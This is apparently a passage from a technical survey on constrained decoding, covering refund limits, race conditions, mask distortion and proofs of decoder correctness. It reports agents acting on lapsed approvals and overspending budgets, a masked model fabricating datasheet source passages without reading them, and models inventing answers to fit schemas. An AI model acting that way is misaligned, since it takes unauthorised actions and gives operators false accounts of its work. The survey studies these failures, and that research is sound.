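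Some of CoDA's constraints depend on earlier steps. In travel tasks, for example, the agent may reserve a hotel only if the user named it or an approved search returned it. CoDA withholds the tools that need a hotel name until the agent has one from either source. But none of its constraints keeps a running total, which the shop's daily limit requires.

### Two refunds and one limit

Rule 4 of the refund example limits each customer to 200 dollars in refunds per day. It has the same form as Ray's cap on transfers, so a gate with a record of every earlier refund can enforce it. Suppose the shop raises the limit for a single refund in rule 2 to 150 dollars. A customer who has received no refunds today returns two 120-dollar coffee machines and opens a separate chat for each.

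1. In the first chat, the software reads a daily total of 0. The mask allows up to 150 dollars, and the model writes a refund of 120.
2. Before the payment goes out, the software for the second chat also reads a total of 0. Its mask allows the same amounts, and the model again writes 120.
3. The payment service carries out both refunds, and the customer receives 240 dollars.

Both records satisfied all the rules when the model wrote them, and neither decoder made a mistake. If the chats had happened one after the other, the second decoder would have read a total of 120 and allowed at most 80. Ray's theorem assumes a gate with a record of every action already carried out, but here each decoder had no record of an action that was about to happen. Agent-C has the same limitation. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data while the agent works, which is reasonable for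 a benchmark but not for a busy shop.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of it in language-model agents and used a benchmark of 66 tasks. Combining three countermeasures, including rewritten prompts and monitoring for changed data, reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12 to 8 percent.

The payment service can prevent the double refund by checking the total again when it executes each payment. For the first refund it computes 0 + 120 = 120, which is within the limit, so it pays and records the new total. For the second it computes 120 + 120 = 240 and refuses. The check and the update have to be a single step that no other process can interrupt. Otherwise the service could read the old total for both refunds and pay both.

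Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested several agents drawing on a shared budget at the same time. They overspent in all 30 runs without coordination, but in none of 30 runs with a lock, which lets only one process at a time check and update the budget. Khan also collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets in real use, though many had other causes, such as endless retries.

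Approvals can become outdated, as totals can. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered the action the agent took. In the other 5, the approval had covered the action, but the facts it relied on had changed, for example because somebody had rewritten a script after it was approved.

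Telling the model to watch for such changes is not enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the rule about approvals. When an approval lapsed without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up its status. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the three commercial models, but a smaller share of those by the two open ones. In another test, the approval changed after the model's last turn, and standard agent software carried out 28 unauthorised changes in 23 runs. No decoder could have prevented these, because the model wrote nothing after the approval changed.

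A check at the moment of execution refused all 28, adding less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50. But the service has to check that the facts apply to the same approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a support ticket has moved from version 7 to version 8. Approval 3 is still valid but covers version 7, and the ticket's owner has withdrawn approval 4, which covered version 8. If the service checks separately whether a valid approval exists and whether some approval names the current version, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

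Instead of checking a second time, the shop could lock the customer's record before the model starts to write and release it after the payment. The total that the mask relied on would then still be correct when the money goes out. But the customer's other requests would have to wait while the model writes, and the software would need a way to release the record if a run crashes.

A reservation causes less delay. Before the model writes, the ledger sets aside part of the customer's allowance, and the mask limits the refund to that part. If the first chat reserves 120 dollars, the second finds only 80 available. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, distinguishes such a reservation from an advance check, which sets nothing aside and so can't guarantee what will be available at the time of use. If it remains unclear whether an action took place, that system normally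 charges the full reservation. *TrustBound* (2026), a design for payments by agents, also keeps money reserved when it may already have been spent. If an agent has claimed 300 dollars of a 500-dollar travel budget, those 300 dollars stay reserved even after the agent loses permission to spend more.

This kind of caution ties up money. The software often has to reserve an amount before the final amount is known, and Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost. In the shop, a chat that reserves 150 dollars for a 20-dollar refund could block a legitimate refund in another chat.

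A reservation still relies on the payment service to use it up in the same step as the payment. Otherwise, a program that sends the same record twice could collect the refund twice. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system that deducts the quota and uses up the approval before a tool runs. A crash after the deduction but before the tool runs may waste part of the quota, but cannot lead to overspending.

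Schneider also requires the monitor to see every relevant action, which a decoder cannot do by itself. An employee who issues a refund by hand adds to the customer's daily total without involving the model. The payment service handles both kinds of refund, so the shop has to keep the total and enforce the limit there, even if every decoder works perfectly.

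## What new errors can constraints cause?

Most of the errors described so far got past a decoder because its rules or facts didn't cover them. But a mask can also cause errors. When it blocks what a model was about to write, the model has to write something else, and the result can be a valid output that the model would almost never have produced without the mask.

### Why masking distorts a model's choices

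Suppose a model writes two tokens, each A or B with equal probability, and a rule forbids AA. Without a mask, AA, AB, BA and BB each have probability 1/4. If the software ran the model many times and threw away every AA, the other three would each make up a third of the results. This is the conditional distribution, the model's own distribution given that the whole output is valid.

A mask gives a different result. It allows both A and B as the first token, because each can begin a valid output, so the model still starts with A half the time. The model must then write B, so AB has a probability of 1/2, while BA and BB stay at 1/4. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer et al., 2024) uses this example to show that masking shifts all of a forbidden output's probability onto valid outputs with the same beginning.

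The effect is larger when the model has strong preferences. If the model would follow A with another A 99.99 percent of the time, AB should make up about 0.01 percent of the valid outputs, but masked decoding still produces it half the time.

To see where the difference comes from, let *Z*(*w*) be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens after prefix *w*. The mask divides by this number at every step, so a finished output *y* of *n* tokens has the probability

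$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z(w_0)\,Z(w_1)\cdots Z(w_{n-1})},$$

where *w*ᵢ is the first *i* tokens of *y*. The conditional distribution instead divides *p*(*y*) by a single number, the probability that the unmasked model produces a valid output at all. That number is the same for every output, so the odds between valid outputs don't change. The mask's divisor varies, and it gives the largest boost to outputs that pass through points where the model strongly preferred a blocked token.

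Because *Z* is never greater than 1, an exact mask never makes a valid output less likely. The distortion affects only which valid outputs replace the invalid ones.

Alpay and Senturk prove what the correct probability of the next token would be:

$$p(v \mid w, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid w)\cdot\frac{h(wv)}{h(w)}.$$

Here *h*(*w*) is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from *w*, ends with a valid output. In the first example, *h* is 3/4 at the start and 1/2 after A, so the model should begin with A one third of the time. A mask depends only on whether *h*(*wv*) is zero.

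*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library wants the rank of a matrix. The function for this was called `matrix_rank` in older versions and is called `linalg.matrix_rank` in newer ones. The model assigns a probability of 57.44 percent to the old name, 19.21 percent to the new one, and 0.20 percent to `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself.

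A decoder that allows only functions in version 2.0 proceeds as follows:

1. The model starts with `matrix`, which has a probability of 60.46 percent. The mask allows it because some current functions begin that way.
2. The model adds an underscore.
3. It now gives `rank` a probability of 99.59 percent, but the mask blocks it. The most probable remaining token is `power`.

The mask raises the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20 to 57.70 percent, but raises that of the correct function only to 20.12 percent. Under the conditional distribution, the correct function would have at least 45 percent and `matrix_power` about half a percent. Without the mask, the model would most likely have called the old function and the program would have stopped with an error, whereas the masked model most likely calls a real function that does the wrong calculation.

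### Corrections and their cost

Resampling whole outputs gives exactly the conditional distribution, but it can take many attempts. If each token has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule, an output of 500 tokens needs about 150 attempts on average.

AdapTrack, built by Yongmin Li and colleagues, backtracks only after the mask blocks a token. When the mask blocks `rank`, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of `matrix` as the first token, which falls from 60.46 percent to 0.55 percent. It therefore keeps `matrix` with a probability of about 0.9 percent and otherwise deletes it and picks another first token. Li and colleagues prove that this preserves the model's odds between the valid outputs AdapTrack has explored.

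One test of AdapTrack used 419 functions that the TensorFlow library now offers only under longer names. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the correct current name in 7.2 percent of cases without constraints, 18.4 percent with a mask and 54.9 percent with AdapTrack. In 1,000 real program files, the shares were 21.7, 35.6 and 49.3 percent, respectively. The mask helped in both tests but missed many correct answers that the model ranked highly. On the 419 functions, AdapTrack needed about 60 percent more model runs than plain masking.

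Melcer and colleagues also backtrack part of the way, but accept some remaining distortion to save time. They asked a model to write short texts without a given vowel. With a mask that blocked the letter "i", the model wrote instructions for tying a tie that included folding one end over by "four and a half unches". This misspelling of "inches" obeyed the rule but was not the intended result. Human raters gave the masked texts an average of 3.56 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.52 for partial backtracking and 4.68 for text without constraints. Partial backtracking ran the model 4.2 times per token of output. A method that returns to the beginning after every error needed 321 runs per token and often produced only a few words before it reached the limit.

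Another approach is to estimate *h* in advance, since calculating it exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, which is infeasible. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model for each grammar, records which are valid, and uses them to train a small model that predicts the chance of a valid ending from the parser's current state, the symbol in progress and the next token. Multiplying the masked probabilities by this prediction cut the distance from the conditional distribution to between a fifth and a quarter on average, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Methods that correct the distribution by repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as masking. One of these, described in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), always returns a valid output and comes closer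 to the conditional distribution the longer it runs.

A simpler remedy is to let the model write a free draft before it fills in the form. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures how far a mask moves the model's next-token distribution and shows that the distance is log(1/*Z*), where *Z* is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. A suitable draft in the prompt raises *Z*, so the mask changes the distribution less. A draft also gives the model space to write out intermediate steps. *The Constraint Tax* points out that small models may need to do this and that a schema designed for software often has no place for such steps.

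None of these corrections helps if the rule excludes the right answer. In the refund example, the model put a quarter of its probability on "maybe", which the rule doesn't allow. If both allowed decisions are equally likely to lead to a valid record, the mask already produces the conditional distribution. The model still approves the refund 93 percent of the time, and the output still doesn't reflect the probability the model put on "maybe".

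### When the constraint excludes valid outputs

Biagiola and colleagues studied what happens when a decoder excludes outputs that its user would accept. The problem arises with programs that the model is likely to write and the user wants, but the constraint doesn't allow.

The type-constrained decoder for TypeScript causes new errors because it supports only part of the language. Biagiola and colleagues generated about 100,000 programs with six models, half of them with the decoder and half without. In nearly every setting, the unconstrained programs passed their tests significantly more often. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent of one set of tasks without constraints and 72.3 percent with them. Even the share of its programs that compiled fell, from 98.1 to 90.9 percent, partly because some constrained programs were left unfinished.

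This result differs from the original evaluation, in which the decoder raised the share of correct programs. That evaluation used constraints only to regenerate programs that the official compiler had rejected, whereas Biagiola and colleagues applied them to every program, including those that would have compiled anyway. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints, the decoder's type checker rejected 982, or 23 percent.

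One of these programs counts even and odd palindromes, which are numbers that read the same in both directions. Without constraints, the model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows but the decoder doesn't. With constraints, the model had already written `is` when the decoder blocked the rest of the name, so the model continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. The program was well typed but wrong, because `isNaN` is false for every ordinary number and a count based on it finds no palindromes. In other cases, the same substitution made the model repeat itself until it reached the limit.

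To find out how much of the loss came from excluding valid outputs, the researchers turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They could write a complete grammar for it and then remove features one at a time. Three models each attempted 100 tasks ten times. The table shows how often the result matched the reference document exactly:

| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
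|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal because that model made many syntax errors. It did not help the largest model, which already made almost none.

Forbidding the space before the equals sign reduced the largest model's score by 97 percent, even though `port= 8080` means the same as `port = 8080`. The model ran out of time in 86.5 percent of attempts and reached the token limit in another 10.6 percent, so nearly all of these failures were easy to notice. This is an extreme case. Qwen2.5 32B lost almost nothing under the same rule, and a longer time limit might have let some of the largest model's attempts succeed. But the result shows that a developer can't judge the damage from how important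 the excluded feature looks. Banning comments, for comparison, harmed none of the models.

Training can reduce the mismatch. When Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for writing programs that the TypeScript decoder accepts, its score with constraints rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below the retrained model's 82.0 percent without constraints.

### The datasheet that the model never opened

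A mask can also block an action the model needs to take before it answers. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes such a case from the chipmaker Infineon, where an agent extracts values such as supply currents from electronic component datasheets. The agent has tools to open a datasheet, search it and read its tables. For each value, it must also return the passage the value comes from.

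To get well-formed answers, the developers attached a JSON schema to every request. With Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the final answer, but the server running the open model Qwen turned the same setting into a mask that applied from the first token. The mask blocked tool calls because they begin with a special token that doesn't fit the schema. Qwen therefore couldn't open the datasheet, and it filled in the form with a value and an invented source passage.

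The system's main check, which compared the value with the datasheet, passed all these answers. The values were right, but the model probably hadn't remembered them, because a separate mistake in the prompt revealed the expected answers at the time. After fixing the mistake, the developers gave a newer version of Qwen the same 25 questions without any datasheet. It answered only five, all incorrectly. In ordinary use, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer, the same mask would probably have produced well-formed wrong values.

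A person noticed the problem because the log of tool calls was empty. The developers then removed the schema from the requests and had the model submit its answer through a tool call. With that change, the model read the datasheets. Their software now flags any apparently correct answer for which the agent made no call to navigate the datasheet. This check doesn't establish that the agent read the right document. When Ye and Lin secretly replaced the datasheet with one for a different component, agents could pass the check by searching the wrong document.

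Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, reproduced the loss of tool calls in several open models and traced it to the same cause. They solve this by running the model twice, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema to format the result.

Constraints can make certification harder by hiding errors. Without a mask, an answer in prose or a call to a missing function usually causes an error in the next program, which gives the operator a crude warning without any extra checks. The mask removes this warning but may leave the underlying problem in place. A certifier that checks only the format then misses the problem, and one that checks the answer needs an independent source to compare it with. To establish that the agent consulted a source, the certifier also needs the log, because the finished record may look the same whether or not the agent did.

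### Allowing the model to answer "unknown"

If a schema has no place for "I don't know", a model that follows it has to invent something. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with questions that had no answer. In one set, models had to describe how people were reacting to a social media post. They saw that it had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The schema was given only in the prompt, so the models could still break it.

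GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 cases when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when the schema required a sentiment from a fixed list. When Usman added "insufficient evidence" to the list and let the other fields stay empty, GPT-5.5 invented none. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the strict form all 40 times and explained why in prose, but a mask would have blocked those refusals.

The type of field matters too. In a second set of questions, the models had to summarise a support call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list, and it invented one in all 20 cases. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field.

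Developers can therefore prevent some errors by adding options such as "unknown", "needs clarification" or "refused" wherever a schema requires a choice. The refund assistant could have a third decision, "refer", which passes the request to an employee. But a model may not use an option just because it is allowed. Even with the extra option available, all nine open models in Usman's test invented reactions in at least 60 percent of cases. Usman also ran five of them with a real mask that allowed "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, they never chose that option for the sentiment, although two of them sometimes chose it for another field. OrderBench's schema let models ask for clarification or reject an order, but some still accepted many unsafe orders.

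The arithmetic of masking helps explain this. Suppose the shop adds "refer" to the list, and the refund model gives "approve" a probability of 0.70, "deny" 0.05, "maybe" 0.23 and "refer" 0.02. The mask removes "maybe" and divides the rest by 0.77, so "approve" rises to 0.91 and "refer" to only 0.03. Most of the probability of "maybe" goes to "approve", even though "refer" expresses much the same doubt as "maybe". A prompt that explains when to use "refer" may help, because it changes the model's own probabilities.

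Under a mask, a model can choose a correct option less often even when the prompt explains that option. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked three small models to choose one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. The prompt described the "None" option, and the mask always allowed it. For English requests that no tool could handle, the smallest model correctly declined 65.0 percent of the time when it wrote freely and 35.5 percent with the mask. Its tool choices improved with the mask, from 26 to 43 percent correct. Across the three models and two languages, the mask and the one-line limit that came with it significantly reduced correct refusals in four of six cases and significantly increased them in none.

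Lee also examined how much probability the models had placed on forbidden tokens before the mask applied. The risk that the mask would turn a correct refusal into a tool call rose steeply when this share exceeded about 48 percent, but below that level the share did not predict the error. A decoder could easily record the share and send the cases with the highest values to a person for review. However, Lee did not test this approach and found the threshold only in an exploratory analysis of small models.

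## Can the decoder be certified once, so that its outputs need no check?

A shop that pays thousands of refunds a day can check every record before it pays, or it can establish once that its decoder never writes an invalid record and then trust its output. A mathematical proof about the decoder covers every output, including rare ones that no tester would think of. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, and someone still has to know that the decoder that ran is the one the proof covers.

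### Two ways to trust a compiler

Compiler developers have faced the same choice for decades. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it can turn a correct program into a faulty one. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, together with a computer-checked proof that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies. Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced the alternative, translation validation, in 1998. It leaves the compiler unproved, and a separate program checks after each run that the machine code matches the source code.

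CompCert's proof seems to have been worth the effort. When Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs in 2011, they reported more than 325 new bugs. All the ones they found in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover.

The case for proving a decoder correct is weaker in one respect. Translation validation is hard because no program can always tell whether two other programs behave alike, but checking whether a refund record fits its schema is easy. If the shop only wants to be sure that each record is valid, it can check every one with little computation.

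A check on finished outputs can't reveal a mask that wrongly blocks valid tokens, because the model then writes some other valid output, which passes. A proof that the decoder is complete rules out this error, and a proof that it never reaches a dead end rules out many failed runs.

Bhat and colleagues point to earlier work on parsers in which some researchers proved a parser generator correct, while others checked each generated parser. The second method is an intermediate option because it needs a check for every grammar but not for every text.

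### A machine-checked decoder

The decoder that Bhat and colleagues proved correct is GreatGramma, an algorithm by Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*. Park and D'Antoni also worked on the proof. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so readers don't have to trust the authors' reasoning. (An AI assistant helped to join the smaller results into the full proof, and Lean checked its suggestions too.)

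GreatGramma does most of its computation before generation starts. It works out which sequences of grammar symbols each token could produce from each lexer state, then sorts the sequences by whether the parser can accept them always, never or only sometimes. In a language of sums with brackets, a plus sign is always acceptable after a number and a second number never is, but whether a closing bracket is acceptable depends on the parser's stack. Only cases that depend on the stack need a test during generation.

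Bhat and colleagues had to prove that this shortcut never changes the answer. Their theorem, that the checker is both sound and complete, has four main assumptions:

- Every character is also a token by itself, and no token is empty.
- The lexer never recognises an empty symbol.
- The lexer and the parser have no states from which they cannot finish.
- Some white-space character ends any symbol that comes before it, and the parser ignores it.

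The assumption about white space makes the preparation possible. Neighbouring symbols can merge, as when two plus signs become the single operator `++` in some languages, but a space between them prevents this. If the model can always insert a space, any symbol can follow any other, so GreatGramma needs to examine only the symbols that a token completes and one more symbol after them, rather than endless sequences.

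Python and YAML, a format for configuration files, may not satisfy this assumption. In Python, a line's indentation determines whether it belongs to a loop, so a parser can't ignore the indentation. A decoder for Python might still work correctly, but this theorem wouldn't show it.

The decoder therefore has to be certified once for the algorithm and again for each grammar. Somebody has to prove that the lexer and parser for a new grammar meet the theorem's assumptions, as Bhat and colleagues did for a simple version of JSON. Their theorem doesn't cover the step from a written grammar to a lexer and parser, where a developer could also make a mistake. One search in the proved program can take exponential time, because they wrote it to be easy to prove correct rather than fast. A provider that runs faster code would need another proof that its code gives the same answers.

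### The end token in the wrong place

The bug that the proof revealed in the published version of GreatGramma shows up when a symbol has the pattern `(ab)*a`, which means any number of repetitions of `ab` followed by an `a`. The texts `a`, `aba` and `ababa` match the pattern, but `ab` does not. The lexer recognises the symbol with an automaton that has two states:

1. In the start state, the automaton needs an `a`. When it reads one, it moves to the second state.
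2. In the second state, the symbol may be complete. If the automaton reads a `b` instead, it returns to the start state, because another `a` has to follow.

The published algorithm allowed the end token in the start state so that the model could stop before writing anything. But the automaton returns to the start state after `ab`, so the decoder would also let the model stop there, in the middle of a symbol. Bhat and colleagues fixed the bug by adding a separate start state that the lexer never returns to while reading a symbol.

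The bug affects only patterns that lead back to the start state, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. A parser run on the finished output would catch it at once.

Other decoders have had worse faults. Park and colleagues found implementations that blocked valid tokens, and others that never finished preparing some simple grammars. Another decoder, XGrammar, failed to compile one of their test grammars and went into an endless loop or crashed on others. A proof helps most with wrongly blocked tokens, which are harder for an operator to notice than a crash.

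### Exceptions in the providers' guides

Most developers use a decoder that their provider runs and that they can't inspect. OpenAI tells them that responses will always fit the schema and that there is "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". But providers' documentation lists exceptions, including the refusals and cut-off outputs mentioned earlier.

An example in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* shows a response with a refusal in a separate field and no record. The receiving program has to check for that field before it looks for a decision and an amount.

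Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* (2025) lists incomplete JSON, unclosed strings and repeated line breaks among the common symptoms of trouble. A sound mask may not prevent the line breaks, because JSON allows any amount of white space between symbols. A decoder that follows the standard can allow blank lines until the output reaches its length limit, since the prefix remains viable throughout.

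Providers also differ in how they treat parts of a schema that they don't support. According to dottxt's *Supported JSON Schema Features*, a request whose schema contains an unsupported keyword fails with an error message that identifies the problem. Databricks warns that its model services don't enforce limits on length or size, such as `maxLength`. Rejecting the request is safer because the developer learns about the problem immediately. If the limit just isn't enforced, a shop that limits the explanation of a refund to 200 characters may wrongly believe that the decoder applies the limit.

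In 2026, one user on OpenAI's community forum reported nonsense text inside string values, just before the closing quotation mark, and another reported JSON output that was sometimes followed by a copy of itself. These reports are unconfirmed, but they illustrate what a format check can add. A strict parser would reject the duplicated JSON, but both the parser and a correct mask would accept the nonsense, because a JSON string may contain almost any text.

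A program that receives structured output therefore still needs to check that the response is complete, is not a refusal and fits the full schema. These checks are short and don't depend on how well the provider built its decoder.

### Bounds on a model before release

For rules that no mask enforces, an operator might try to certify the model itself. If a model almost never writes insecure code, perhaps nobody needs to check each program. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has some property. An estimate from samples could be wrong by chance, but these limits can't. The method builds a tree of possible responses:

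1. It selects the most probable text that it hasn't dealt with yet.
2. If the text is unfinished, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. If the text is finished, a test program decides whether it has the property.
4. It updates the limits and repeats the process.

Suppose that the finished texts that passed the test have a total probability of 0.60, those that failed have 0.15, and the method hasn't yet explored the remaining 0.25. The probability of a good response is then at least 0.60, and at most 0.85 if all the unexplored responses are good. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no strategy deals with all texts above a chosen probability in fewer runs of the model than always extending the most probable text.

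The tests covered five open models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of a good response was below 0.9, and as safe otherwise. In the test on insecure code, the method classified between 97 and 155 prompts as risky, depending on the model, and between 19 and 59 as safe. It could not decide the other 120 to 161. On toxic language, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. Each prompt took about two minutes.

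The method can also support statements about many prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues combined requests for people's email addresses with instructions designed to make a model misbehave. They found, with 95 percent confidence, that for each model at least 42 percent of these combinations had more than a 10 percent chance of revealing an address from a leaked collection.

The responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens, which is enough for a refund record but not for most programs. Longer responses require more computation because the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. The limits also apply only to the model's own probabilities. A mask changes those, so a limit on toxic text from the unmasked model doesn't apply to the masked one.

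The method's bounds could still be useful to someone who builds a decoder. If the property is that the output fits a grammar, the method bounds *h* at the start of the text, which is the chance that the unmasked model produces a valid output. An operator who resamples whole outputs until one is valid needs 1/*h* attempts on average, so a lower limit of 0.60 on *h* means an average of fewer than two for that prompt.

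### Bounds on off-topic answers

BEAVER examines one prompt at a time, but an attacker can choose any prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that holds for every prompt. Its method, VALID, is for chatbots that should stay on one subject, such as medicine. VALID uses a second, smaller model called the guide, which is trained only on texts on that subject and does not receive the user's prompt.

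The main model proposes a response *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*. Let *L*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the main model gives to this response and *G*(*y*) the probability that the guide gives to it. The software accepts the response only if

$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, G(y),$$

where *k* sets how strict the test is. If the response fails, the main model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system declines to answer. On any one attempt, the chance that the model proposes *y* and the software accepts it is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). Over all *T* attempts, the chance that the system returns *y* is therefore at most

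$$2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so no choice of prompt can raise the bound. Suppose *k* is 5, *T* is 1, and the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer about cars a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, roughly one in a thousand. The system returns that answer with a probability of at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the guide gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 1/4, the bound is far above 1 and doesn't restrict the answer.

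The bound applies to each exact text separately, so the chance of producing some off-topic text can be much higher. A chatbot that handles ten requests per second receives about 315 million a year. If the bound for one off-topic text is one in a billion, that text appears at most once in three years on average. But if a million different off-topic texts each have this bound, one of them could appear every 100 seconds on average. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing over all unwanted texts is infeasible, and instead report the worst bound within a finite collection of off-topic texts.

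VALID also requires a check on each output, because the bound holds only if the software compares the two probabilities for every response. An answer can stay on the subject of medicine and still be wrong.

### Why a low probability doesn't certify an output

Suppose someone proves that the refund assistant breaks a rule in at most 0.1 percent of cases. Then 10,000 records could include about ten violations. Every record comes with the same guarantee, so the payment software can't use it to decide which records to refuse.

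The guarantee may still be enough for the shop. If each violation costs 50 dollars, the expected loss is at most 5 cents per refund, and the shop might reasonably pay refunds without further checks. The shop would be less comfortable with the same guarantee if a single violation could put it out of business.

An error probability of exactly zero is different because it rules out an error in every output. A sound mask guarantees this for violations of the rules in its specification, but the shop's bank can't tell whether a mask was used.

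### Proving to an outsider how a model ran

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes a way for a provider to prove to its clients how it generated a response. The proof hides the model's weights, any secret instructions and the model's hidden reasoning. In the version that Song tested most recently, it works as follows:

1. Before offering the model, the provider publishes a commitment. This is a short code that fixes the weights, the secret instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, so that the provider can't change them later without detection.
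2. The model answers a request in the normal way, while other software records intermediate results. The provider then commits to this record.
3. The client or an auditor supplies a random seed, which selects parts of the computation for checking. Because the provider has already committed to its record, it can't correct only the selected parts.
4. The provider computes a proof that the selected parts are correct, and the client verifies it on an ordinary processor.

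Such spot checks can miss small-scale cheating. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. The checks are meant to catch large-scale cheating, such as running a cheaper model than the one advertised.

Song treats schemas more strictly. The software turns the client's public schema into a finite automaton with at most 128 states. The proof shows that the automaton's current state allowed each token and that the automaton then moved to the right state. A provider therefore can't include any token that breaks the schema. Requests are rejected if their schemas use unsupported features, such as a rule that all items in a list must differ.

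The proof also has to show that the provider applied the whole mask correctly for the spot-checked tokens. In the tested model, the mask is a list of 151,936 zeros and ones, and checking every entry through the automaton would take too long. The proof instead treats the provider's list and the correct list as polynomials and compares their values at one random point. If the lists differ anywhere, the two values match with probability below 2⁻¹⁸⁶.

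These proofs take a lot of computation. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, generating a response took 5.5 seconds, while producing the proof took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long. The proof was 8 mebibytes and took 11 seconds to verify. Song suggests proving only about 1 percent of responses, chosen at random, so that proving takes no more computation than running the model.

The client can check whether a visible record fits the schema by parsing it. An ordinary parser reads a 40-character refund record in a few microseconds, about a million times faster than the client could verify Song's proof. Parsing needs no help from the provider, and the payment software has to parse the record anyway to find the amount. Parsing is also fast compared with constrained decoding itself, for which Park and colleagues measured 5 to 32 milliseconds to compute the mask for a single token.

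For the format of a visible output, it doesn't matter whether a mask was in force. If the record fits the schema, the bank can use it, however the shop produced it. Song's proof is valuable for facts that nobody can learn from the text, such as which model wrote it and under which secret instructions. But it doesn't establish that information the model received from outside was true. It could show that the model received a price of 60 dollars from the shop's database, but not that the customer paid 60 dollars.

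### Grounds for a public claim

Some outputs are claims that the public is supposed to believe. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, imagines a citizen who asks a usually accurate chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that the chatbot's reliability doesn't entitle it to answer yes or no, because reliability describes its answers in general and gives no grounds for this one. People who are expected to rely on the answer must be able to find its grounds and challenge them.

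To the objection that nobody demands this of every human speaker, Jülich replies that journalists and experts can later face corrections, lawsuits or a loss of reputation for their claims. A machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly accountable for it. He therefore proposes that, on high-stakes matters, a system should assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined".

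In his example, an official standard counts a payment as corrupt only if it is worth at least 500,000 dollars, among other conditions. The first records show a value between 300,000 and 800,000 dollars, so the system answers "Undetermined". Later documents narrow the range to between 760,000 and 840,000 dollars, so the payment meets this condition. Because the certificate states the threshold, a citizen who accepts that finding can still ask who set the threshold and why.

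Better engineering can't always remove the need for a third answer, "Undetermined". Jülich proves that a system that gives a valid certificate for a yes or a no in every case would amount to a procedure that decides every case. Where no such procedure exists, designers have to allow "Undetermined", give some verdicts without a certificate, treat missing evidence as a no, or exclude the difficult cases. A schema that offers only "yes" and "no" rules out "Undetermined".

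People trust many devices that somebody tested only once. Customers, for example, accept the reading of a shop's scale because an inspector has approved it. Jülich's standard allows for this, since a general guarantee can form part of a certificate if declared rules state what follows from it. But he separates claims about a system's own computation from claims about the world. A machine-checked decoder can support the claim that a record has the right format, much as the inspection supports the reading of the scale. It can't support the claim that a secretary took a bribe or that a kettle was not defective. A kettle is hardly high-stakes in Jülich's sense, but a customer whose refund the shop has denied would still learn more from the technician's report than from a proof about the decoder.

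## What can an external certifier guarantee, and where does it fail?

An external certifier judges each output individually. Koomullil holds that any generator with some chance of an invalid output needs such a check after it. Even a tiny chance adds up over many outputs. If a shop pays a million refunds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an invalid record, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one invalid record. But a sound mask reduces the chance to zero for the rules in its specification, so Koomullil's argument supports a check only for rules outside that specification.

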